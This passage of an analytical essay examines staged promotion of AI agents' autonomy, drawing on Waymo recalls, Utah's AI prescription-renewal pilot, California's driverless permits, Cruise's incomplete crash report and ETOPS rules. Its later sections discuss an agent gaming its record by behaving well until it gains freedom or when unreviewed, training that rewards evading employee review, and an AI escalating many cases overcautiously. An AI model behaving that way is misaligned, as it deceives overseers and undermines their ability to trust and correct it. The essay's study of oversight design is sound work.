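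In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix was complete. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in broad use for only about two months. If the release caused ten incidents in that time and 15 more followed over the next four months, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by a quarter. But the later incidents do show that some causes remained. The fix had never addressed one of them, the remote assistant's wrong answer in January.

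St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. The 12 citations linked to the defect came within about seven weeks. At that rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November. Receiving none is good evidence of improvement if the authorities still issue citations as readily as before. It is weaker evidence that the cars no longer pass buses, because violations don't always lead to citations, and the first known one didn't.

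People break these laws too, an estimated 42 million times a year according to Education Week (2026). That number doesn't show whether people break them more often per bus than Waymo's cars did. Even if Waymo's cars had a better record than people, Waymo couldn't have used it to predict how its next release would behave.

Waymo had a separate series of failures on freeways. Earlier in 2026 it had recalled its cars because they might enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. NHTSA describes the interim remedy as restricting freeway driving. Waymo later returned to freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere.

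Millions of miles on city streets had given the cars little experience of closed freeway lanes. Waymo had also been cautious about expansion. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes its process of closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Because Waymo treated freeway driving as a separate permission, it could withdraw that permission without stopping its city service.

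### When the model, prompt or tools change

Waymo's August release changed one part of the software and also altered behaviour in a situation the change wasn't meant to address. An operator who replaces an agent's model, rewrites its prompt or gives it a new tool faces the same risk, and has to decide how much of the agent's old record still applies.

The strictest choice is a full reset, in which each new version starts at the lowest level with no record. This protects against surprises like Waymo's. But a retailer that often changes models would never build up a long record, and it would have a reason to delay security fixes to keep the record it had. A reset rule could exempt small changes, but it's hard to know which changes are small, since merely rewording instructions can make a model do worse.

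A retailer can give partial credit by counting each old decision as, say, a tenth of a new one, but the fraction is a guess. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, from November 2026, replaces the guess with a direct comparison. The operator freezes the new version, then runs both versions on cases that nobody used to develop the new one. The new version must improve meaningfully on at least one stated objective and must not decline by more than a set tolerance on any protected capability.

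The comparison for protected capabilities is with a fixed reference version, not the latest one, because small losses add up. If the operator wants to replace the reference, the new one must first pass a bridge test against the old one, with a tolerance of its own. After k replacements,

largest total loss = ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

where ε is the tolerance for the current version and each ρ is the tolerance of one bridge test. If the retailer sets every tolerance at 0.2 percentage points and replaces the reference four times, its agent could get one point worse without failing a test. An agent that started with 0.5% of refunds wrong could end up with 1.5%. The limit holds only if the retailer keeps the same measure and the same mix of cases throughout, so it gives no protection when the surroundings change.

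An automated grader can also spoil the comparison by favouring a new version's writing style. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore checks the grader against a more trusted procedure, such as human judges, separately for each version. The paper tested this in a simulation, without real agents, of 3,000 series of ten updates. The grader overrated every update by 0.25, while harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10. The gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 series without the check and in none with it. The check also made the gate stricter, so it accepted only 66% of good updates when each sample had 5,000 cases, though it accepted all of them with 20,000.

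The retailer would need an impractical number of cases to detect small differences in error rates. Under the paper's formula, narrowing the margin of sampling error to 0.1 percentage points takes nearly 10 million comparisons for the first update if there are two measures. At 20,000 decisions a month, that would take 40 years. The formula doesn't take into account that errors are rare, and a method that did would need far fewer cases. Still, comparisons like these detect a general decline much better than a new and unusual mistake.

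The third option is to re-test only what the change could have affected. Shajari distinguishes the validity of evidence from its applicability. A test result from March can remain valid, meaning the test was sound and its data are authentic, but no longer apply because the agent now uses a different payment tool. The system keeps a map of which evidence depends on which components and assumptions. When a component or assumption changes, the system re-examines the evidence that depends on it and recalculates what the agent may do. The retailer could then keep its evidence that the agent recognises eligible orders and repeat only the tests that involve payment.

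Selective re-testing takes less work than a full reset, but it depends on the map between components and evidence. Waymo would have needed a link from the software that predicts other road users to the evidence about stopping for school buses. Engineers may be able to draw such links for components with defined functions. It's harder for a language model, where a new sentence in the prompt could affect almost any decision. A change of model is linked to nearly all the evidence, so selective re-testing comes close to a full reset.

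An approval can also outlast the conditions behind it. Shajari describes a system that authorises and queues a trading order, then lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence. Each change of authority gets a new number, so the order carries number 41 when the current number is 42, and a gateway rejects it unless the system authorises it again. The retailer could apply the same check to refunds that were queued when it changed the agent's model.

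All of these methods need a version that stays the same while the operator evaluates it, so *Evidence-Governed Adoption* prohibits a candidate from modifying itself during its canary. For agents that store lessons from their work, this rule disables part of what makes them useful. An operator could collect the new lessons separately and load them only into the next candidate. Similarly, if developers use a test result to adjust the agent, they have to test the adjusted version on new cases.

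### Bridges between levels

An operator can collect some evidence about the next level before granting it. A shadow run records the agent's decision without carrying it out, and an employee can decide the same case independently. This gives better evidence than approval does, because the agent gets no help and the employee can't approve its proposal without checking it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests shadow runs or required approvals, instead of live execution, for agents that can change records or start processes in other systems.

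The retailer has to audit a sample of the cases where the agent and the employee agree, as well as those where they differ. For example, both would have changed account 132, because both would have read the ticket with the typo. Shadow runs also save no labour, since employees still decide every case.

The main weakness of shadow runs is that the agent's decisions are never carried out. Once the employee acts differently from the agent, the rest of the case follows from the employee's action. If the two differ at one step in 20, only about 36% of 20-step cases finish without a difference, and those are likely to be the easy ones. In a negotiation, like the contract talks that *The Agentic Company OS* leaves in shadow, the other side never responds to the agent's offers. Shadow runs also can't show how customers would react if the agent were in charge. If the agent tends to accept a certain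 false excuse, customers will learn to use it only after the excuse starts working.

Another approach is to widen one dimension of autonomy slightly at a time, for example by raising the cap on refunds from $50 to $75 and later to $100. Most cases under a slightly higher cap resemble those the agent has already handled, so the old record is more relevant than it would be after a jump to $5,000. But small steps can add up. If the retailer accepts a 20% rise in harm at each of ten steps, harm ends up about six times as high. A small step can also introduce a new kind of case. For example, orders above $500 might come with instalment plans, which the agent would first encounter when the cap rose to $525.

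Changing one dimension at a time can miss problems that arise only in combination. The agent might do well on $5,000 refunds with approval and on $50 refunds without it. Neither result shows how it would handle $5,000 refunds without approval, the combination in which mistakes could lose the most money.

The third bridge is to test the removal of review directly. The retailer could let the agent pay a random share of refunds under $20 without approval, then audit them and a similar number of reviewed refunds. Because the selection is random, a difference in error rates between the groups reflects the review rather than the difficulty of the cases. If the true error rates are 2% without review and 0.5% with it, about 860 refunds in each group would give the retailer an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The unreviewed group would include about 13 extra mistakes, costing at most $260,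 and the retailer could correct those that harmed customers.

This is the only one of the three bridges in which the agent acts alone, but it tests only for common mistakes in cases where little money is at stake. Even if none of the 860 unreviewed refunds led to a serious failure, the rate of serious failures could be as high as one in 290. Employees are also still reviewing other refunds during the trial and may notice a problem that affects both groups. The results apply after the promotion only if the agent keeps behaving the same way, and it might deliberately behave differently if it could tell which cases nobody was reviewing.

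For $5,000 refunds, the retailer can't run such a trial without risking the losses it wants to prevent. It could estimate the agent's own error rate from shadow runs on large refunds, and use the trial on small ones to estimate how many mistakes employees catch. But employees probably check a $5,000 refund more carefully than a $20 one, so the retailer would underestimate how many costly mistakes their review prevents.

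## Promotions decided by regulators in medicine, driving and aviation

The retailer in the refund example writes its own gate, runs the agent and keeps the savings from a promotion. In some industries a regulator decides on promotions instead, so the company that gains from a promotion doesn't grant it, but the regulator still relies largely on the company's own records. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, California's permits for driverless cars and the rules for flying twin-engine airliners far from an airport all widen permission in stages, but they differ greatly in what they count.

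### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions in Utah. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 drugs, including ones for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4.

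By law, only licensed professionals can normally prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules so that a company can test an AI product. The terms for Doctronic are in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a licensed physician |
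|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% of renewals each month |

In the middle phase, the AI acts without approval, but physicians still check every decision. This is good design because the state can measure how often the AI goes wrong on its own before anyone reduces the checking. Many operators instead stop measuring when they remove approval.

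The gate between the phases is weaker. The agreement requires Doctronic to report in Phase 1 what share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but sets no pass mark for any of these. Officials must decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

### One count or nine

Accounts of the pilot disagree about what the 250 refers to, but in the agreement it clearly refers to patients "processed through the system". None of the terms applies the number separately to each group of drugs, although the agreement's drug list sorts the medicines into nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health.

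Later accounts describe a stricter rule. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of the nine classes before leaving Phase 1, and Nonalgorithmic also describes a separate count for each group. The agreement lets the office's director amend Doctronic's plan in writing, so the state probably tightened the rule after signing.

Nine counts of 250 require 2,250 reviewed cases, compared with 250 for a single count. Even 250 cases without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of about 1.2%. A single count could also consist mostly of common blood-pressure drugs and include very few anticoagulants, for which a wrong renewal can lead to serious bleeding.

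### What the 91% and the 97% measure

After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases where physicians disagreed with the AI and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of benefits for later phases.

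In May the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. People have since quoted both 91% and 97% as the rate at which physicians agreed with the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information. A second physician then reviewed the questioned cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

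The 91% is the better measure of agreement because the second review covered only renewals that the first physician had questioned, so it could raise the figure but not lower it. The second physicians accepted about two thirds of those, or six percentage points out of nine. This rate is well below 91%, which suggests that the first physicians had picked out more doubtful cases. About 3% of recommended renewals satisfied neither physician. In Phase 3, most renewals like these would go to the pharmacy without any physician seeing them.

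Physicians also disagree with one another, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation reports that they agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a sensible baseline, but two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician may both approve a drug that has become dangerous.

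Physicians also considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The extra renewals would be borderline cases, and physicians' agreement with the more cautious version is weak evidence that the AI would handle those correctly. Doctronic's agreement with the state does not require the company to restart the count after such a change.

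### The medical board's call for a halt

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

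The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal. They said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

The reply is convincing for Phase 1, but the board objected to renewals that no physician has assessed, and those begin in Phase 2. The board only advises the department, so it could not require a change. The people running the programme had less medical knowledge than the board. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes a five-member oversight group of AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

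Two weeks after its refusal, the state conceded part of the medical argument. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that the pharmacy database records which drugs a patient has collected, but not laboratory results, blood pressure or the notes of a physician who decided to stop a drug. The office also accepts that these gaps matter most in treating chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose.

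The office considered requiring access to each patient's health record but decided against it. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people the pilot might help most. Emergency doctors, telehealth companies and pharmacists also renew prescriptions without a full record. The memorandum instead recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and that it note the reason if they decline.

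The office proposed firmer limits on the AI's autonomy for riskier drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed screening questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician's visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. It also proposed a blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone. These recommendations would require laboratory results for four drugs on the list, although the office had defended the list in the same memorandum as already excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

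### The record to September

Nonalgorithmic reports figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained for January to September. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter, so the 72% in the May results must refer to a narrower set of cases. Many requests may end before the AI reaches a recommendation, for example because the drug isn't on the list.

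In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, the rate is at least 2.2%, roughly in line with the 3% from May. Doctronic has said there were no adverse events. Both can be true because physicians had to approve each renewal before the pharmacy received it. The 13 cases are therefore the better guide to what might happen without prior approval.

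Sampling in Phase 3 would reveal such cases slowly. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 2% of them are unsafe. A 5% sample would contain one of the 20 unsafe renewals on average, and none in about one month out of three. The state would also depend on complaints, but a patient who stays on an outdated drug may not know anything is wrong.

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1. ABC News had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. That expectation was optimistic if the count applies to each class separately. Nine classes at 250 requests each would require 2,250, so even the full 2,317 requests would be enough only if they were split almost evenly among the classes. The requests that the AI completed could not have met all nine counts.

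The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The purpose of the pilot is to test renewals without prior approval, and it will collect little evidence about them if it spends most of its term in Phase 1. Both the company and the state therefore have a reason to want Phase 2 to begin.

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, which Nonalgorithmic describes as the work of ten volunteer clinicians. The state can demand changes, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. However, the agreement doesn't specify any result that would send the pilot back a phase, whether a number of complaints, a rate of disagreement or a kind of injury.

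Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots of this kind. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three from October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

### California's permits for driverless cars

In California, a self-driving car company moves to the next stage by applying for a new permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit for testing with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over. A driverless testing permit allows the company to run cars with nobody at the wheel, provided it has a communication link to each car and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. A deployment permit allows it to offer the cars to the public. To carry paying passengers, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has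 its own series of permits.

Driverless testing removes the safety driver who could prevent a crash, just as removing approvals for an agent removes the person who could stop a harmful action. Deployment mostly increases exposure by putting more cars and passengers on the road for more hours.

The DMV rules that took effect in 2018 set no minimum distance and no maximum crash rate. A company applying to deploy had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. During testing, it had to report each crash within ten days and its disengagements once a year. Disengagements are the occasions when the safety driver took over or the system handed back control. A disengagement rate has the same weakness as an override rate, because it depends on how readily the drivers step in.

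Revised rules that the DMV adopted in 2026 require a company to drive 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before it applies for the next permit. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles are safe enough for the roads and conditions in which they will operate. Instead of an annual count of disengagements, companies now report specific problems, such as system failures and cars stranded in traffic.

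The mileage requirement ensures some experience, but meeting it proves little about safety. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have about an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. A car with five times that crash rate would still have a 39% chance. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case and on what it learns after a promotion.

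It has gained a source of information that companies don't control. Police previously could not ticket a car with no driver for a moving violation. Since July 2026, a state law has allowed them to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must forward it to the DMV. An officer who sees a car drive past a stopped school bus can now record the violation, even if nobody is hurt.

The revised rules also give the DMV more options for demotion. It could already suspend a permit immediately if it found an unreasonable risk to the public, and it can now restrict the number of cars, the roads they use, their speed or the weather in which they drive. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a whole service may hesitate to act, so smaller penalties make early action more likely.

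### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, the highest level on the state's scale. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

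On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but that poor internet connections had probably interfered. The employees had decided to rely on the video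 and had not pointed out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the suspension returned the company to the lowest stage. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.

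Cruise had also sent NHTSA a written crash report that left out the dragging. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

The DMV demoted Cruise because of a single event, not its crash rate. Cruise had driven about five million miles without a driver, so one injury would hardly have changed its average. But the event exposed a dangerous response that the software might repeat. Cruise had also omitted the worst part of the crash from its account, so the department could no longer trust its accounts of other events, and its long record was worth little as evidence. The gate had not caught the problem beforehand because test miles were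 unlikely to reveal how the software would respond to having a person under the car.

### Twin-engine airliners and the diversion limit

Aviation has a much older staged promotion. Since 1953, American rules have kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, of an airport where they could land. Piston engines failed often, and an aircraft that lost one over the ocean had to reach land before it lost the other. Jet engines proved far more reliable. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to approve flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. It extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 and has allowed longer times since 2007. Some airliners now have approval for 330 minutes. The scheme is called ETOPS, from "extended-range twin-engine operations".

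Promotion depends on the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, which the FAA measures per 1,000 engine-hours. An hour's flight on two engines counts as two engine-hours. The FAA sets one limit for the worldwide fleet of each airframe-engine combination and another for individual airlines, which must investigate if their own rate exceeds it.

| Longest diversion | World-fleet limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline must investigate above | Chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight |
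|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 in 52 million |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 in 156 million, for a 240-minute diversion |

The last column follows from the world-fleet limits. If each engine shuts down λ times an hour, the flight lasts T hours and the diversion lasts D hours, then

chance of losing both ≈ 2λT × λD = 2λ²TD

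The calculated risk is the chance that either engine stops during the flight, multiplied by the chance that the remaining one stops before the aircraft lands. Doubling the diversion time doubles the risk, but halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter. At each step, the FAA tightened the limit on the shutdown rate enough that the calculated risk fell even though the diversions grew longer. The CASE rule doesn't tighten its objective as an agent improves.

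An aircraft type that seeks approval on its service record normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours. An engine type at the 0.05 limit would have about 12 shutdowns in that time, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. At the 0.01 limit it would have only two or three, so one more or less would change the estimate considerably. Successful aircraft types soon collect far more engine-hours. A hundred twin-engine airliners that each fly 4,000 hours a year add 800,000 engine-hours in that year.

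Airlines also had to qualify for the longer times, because even a good engine could be badly maintained. Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, an airline generally needed about a year's experience with the aircraft and engine before it could fly 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before it could move to 180 minutes.

The FAA approved Boeing's 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport as it entered service in 1995, before it had any record with passengers. Boeing and the engine maker had to analyse the causes of past shutdowns, design against them and run an engine through 3,000 start-and-stop cycles. The FAA could accept this in place of a service record because engineers knew a great deal about how similar engines had failed.

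### When a fleet exceeds the limit

An airline calculates its engine shutdown rate over the previous 12 months. If the rate passes the threshold, the airline must look for common causes and systemic errors, then report its findings and any corrective action to the FAA within 30 days. It doesn't automatically lose its approval, which is sensible for small fleets because they can pass the threshold by chance. Five twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year produce 40,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.025 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the threshold for the longest routes. Even if the true rate were only 0.01, such a fleet would have at least one shutdown in about one year out of three.

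When the problem lies in the engine type, the manufacturer has to find and correct the cause, and the FAA can order repairs or shorten the permitted diversion time for every airline. In April 2018, it cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. Engineers had found that compressor blades could crack after long periods at high thrust. If one engine stopped, the pilots would have to run the other at high thrust, which would make it more likely to fail too.

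The formula for the chance of losing both engines assumes that they fail independently, and this defect broke that assumption. Inspections and earlier engine problems had already shown the mechanism, so finding it did not require a double failure. To prevent shared causes of failure in maintenance, the rules also generally bar airlines from letting the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one visit, since a mechanic who makes a mistake on one may repeat it on the other.

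These precautions can fail. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic after mechanics had fitted mismatched parts during an engine change. The pilots opened a valve that let fuel from the undamaged side flow towards the leak, and both engines stopped. They glided to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. One maintenance error and the pilots' response to it disabled both engines, which no one could have predicted from engine shutdown rates.

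### Why shutdowns made a good gate signal

The three regulators rely on very different evidence.

| | Utah renewals | California cars | ETOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Cases reviewed and physicians' agreement | Test miles, crashes and system failures | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
| Who counts | Doctronic and its physicians, with volunteer clinicians now checking | The company, and police since July 2026 | Airlines and manufacturers, who report to the FAA |
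| Pass mark | None in the agreement | 50,000 miles per testing stage for cars, and a safety case | A published maximum rate |
| What leads to demotion | The state's judgement | The DMV's judgement of risk or honesty | An investigation above a set rate, then the FAA's judgement |

ETOPS worked partly because engine flight hours were comparable. An engine does much the same job on every long flight, and engine types stay in service for decades, so a record from one year is still relevant the next. Engineers could also measure how often engines shut down on shorter routes, where an aircraft was never far from an airport, before regulators allowed the flights on which a shutdown would be most dangerous.

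Shutdowns are also hard to miss or conceal. The pilots know immediately, the flight recorder stores the event, air traffic controllers handle the diversion, and passengers land at a different airport. The airline must report the shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours. An unsuitable prescription, by contrast, may harm a patient months later, and the patient may blame age or illness.

Finally, an engine shutdown is usually survivable because the aircraft can fly on the other engine. The FAA could therefore collect data on hundreds of shutdowns without accepting hundreds of disasters, and it knew how a shutdown could lead to a disaster. California has a less useful precursor in minor crashes, which happen often enough to measure their rate but may have different causes from fatal ones.

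An identity check before each payment could give the retailer a similar signal. The retailer could set a limit on how often the check stops a payment to the wrong account, and lower that limit before raising the cap on refunds. But an engine type may keep its basic design for 30 years, while the retailer replaces its model every three months.

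## How the record could be gamed

The fifth premise of the argument for staged autonomy is that nobody, human or agent, has shaped the record to win the promotion. People can shape it by choosing which cases an agent handles or which mistakes count. Training can unintentionally produce an agent that looks more reliable than it is. Unlike an engine, an agent could also shape its record deliberately, by behaving well until it has enough freedom to do something its operator would have stopped. This last possibility is still mostly theoretical, but in 2026 researchers found some of what it assumes in real models.

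### How people raise a score

Suppose the manager of the refund agent will save four salaries if the agent meets an objective of 99.5% correct decisions. The agent gets 0.1% of domestic refunds wrong and 5% of foreign ones, and a tenth of all refunds are foreign. In a month of 20,000 decisions it makes 118 mistakes against an error budget of 100, so it misses the objective.

The manager could send all foreign refunds to employees. The agent would then make 18 mistakes in 18,000 decisions, with 90 allowed. This split is sensible if the promotion also covers only domestic refunds. It distorts the record if the agent later handles foreign refunds too, because the agent will again make the 118 mistakes on those refunds, with nobody reviewing them.

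The manager could instead reclassify 20 of the mistakes as somebody else's fault, which leaves 98. Each reclassification might be defensible on its own. The mistake on account 132, for example, did begin with a typo in a ticket. Lowering the objective to 99.4% would also work, since it allows 120 mistakes. And if the gate uses the override rate, which is already a weak signal, the manager only has to give employees less time for each refund, so that they reject fewer.

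Disputes over classification also arise at AI companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate. One concerns a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better. The label matters because engineers respond to a misconfiguration by repairing the setup, and the agent keeps its record, whereas evidence of bad goals would be grounds for demotion.

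Developers can have good reasons to change a threshold, so it is hard to tell when one was changed to make a model pass. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. None of this shows that Anthropic revised a threshold in order to pass, but the company both wrote the thresholds and judged whether its models had reached them.

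A record can also look clean because failures weren't being measured. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the same document, notes that the company found an eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Such a gap can be accidental, but a manager who benefits from a month without recorded incidents has little reason to investigate why none were recorded.

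### California's disengagement reports

The annual disengagement reports that California abolished in 2026 had most of these weaknesses. No permit depended on how often safety drivers took over, but journalists ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement, so companies still benefited from reporting a high figure.

The rules covered failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety, and each company judged which takeovers were needed. In mid-2018 Apple began counting only the disengagements it considered important. Its reported rate fell from more than one disengagement per mile to about one every 2,000 miles. Apple's software may have improved too, but most of a change that large must come from the new definition.

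Companies also chose which roads to test on. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. This put it ahead of Waymo, which reported one every 13,219 miles over 1.45 million miles. A year earlier, Baidu had reported one about every 200 miles. Better software, easier routes or a narrower definition of disengagement could each explain an improvement of nearly ninetyfold, and a reader of the reports couldn't tell which did. Six disengagements are also too few to rank Baidu against Waymo. The 95% range for a count of six runs from about 2 to 13, so Baidu's true rate could have been anywhere from one in 8,000 miles to one in 49,000.

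The worst incentive was to have safety drivers delay taking over. A company whose drivers took over at the first sign of trouble reported a higher rate of takeovers than one whose drivers waited, so the ranking penalised caution during tests on public roads.

The reports could mislead without anyone falsifying them, and companies near the top of the table made some of these criticisms themselves. Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt published an essay called *The Disengagement Myth* in January 2020, and Waymo said the following month that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do.

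### Reputations built on cheap sales

Economists have studied a more deliberate version of the problem in online markets. Buyers on eBay rate sellers, and a good rating helps a seller find customers for expensive goods. *Reputation in Online Auctions* (Brown and Morgan, 2006) described sellers who were really selling positive ratings, which came with nearly worthless items priced at about a penny. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving the site than their career average. Some of these sellers were probably struggling rather than cheating, but sellers who exploit their good reputation to cheat buyers before leaving would produce the same pattern.

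Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated a marketplace protected by published trust systems. They showed that a seller could profit by choosing when to be honest and when to cheat. Researchers had often tested such systems only against sellers who cheated at random.

Suppose a seller makes $100 a month from honest $20 sales and has a 5% chance each month of leaving the market anyway. The account is then worth about $100 ÷ 0.05 = $2,000 in future profit. If S is the price of an item that the seller never sends, d is the chance that this costs the seller the account, and L is the value of the account, cheating pays when

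S > d × L

If cheating is sure to lose the seller an account worth $2,000, cheating on a $20 sale loses $1,980 overall, while cheating on a $3,000 sale gains $1,000. The seller's perfect record on hundreds of $20 sales was genuine, but a purely self-interested seller would have had the same record, so it was weak evidence about the $3,000 sale.

The threshold falls if reputations are cheap to replace. If the seller can build a new account with a good record for $250, losing the old one costs $250 instead of $2,000, so cheating is profitable on any item priced above $250. If only half of all cheats lose their accounts, the threshold drops to $125.

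A vendor of refund agents could similarly assign its best engineers to a trial with a $50 cap, win permission for refunds of $5,000, and then move the engineers to the next customer. The retailer could protect itself by making the vendor pay for mistakes, which raises L, or by keeping the cap low, which limits S.

### What training rewards

Even without a scheming vendor, the record can be distorted if developers train the agent on the measurement that the gate uses. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the retailer rewards its agent whenever an employee approves a refund, and training produces two variants.

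| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds in 20,000 | 400 | 800 |
| Share that employees catch | 80% | 25% |
| Rejections | 320 | 200 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 80 | 600 |

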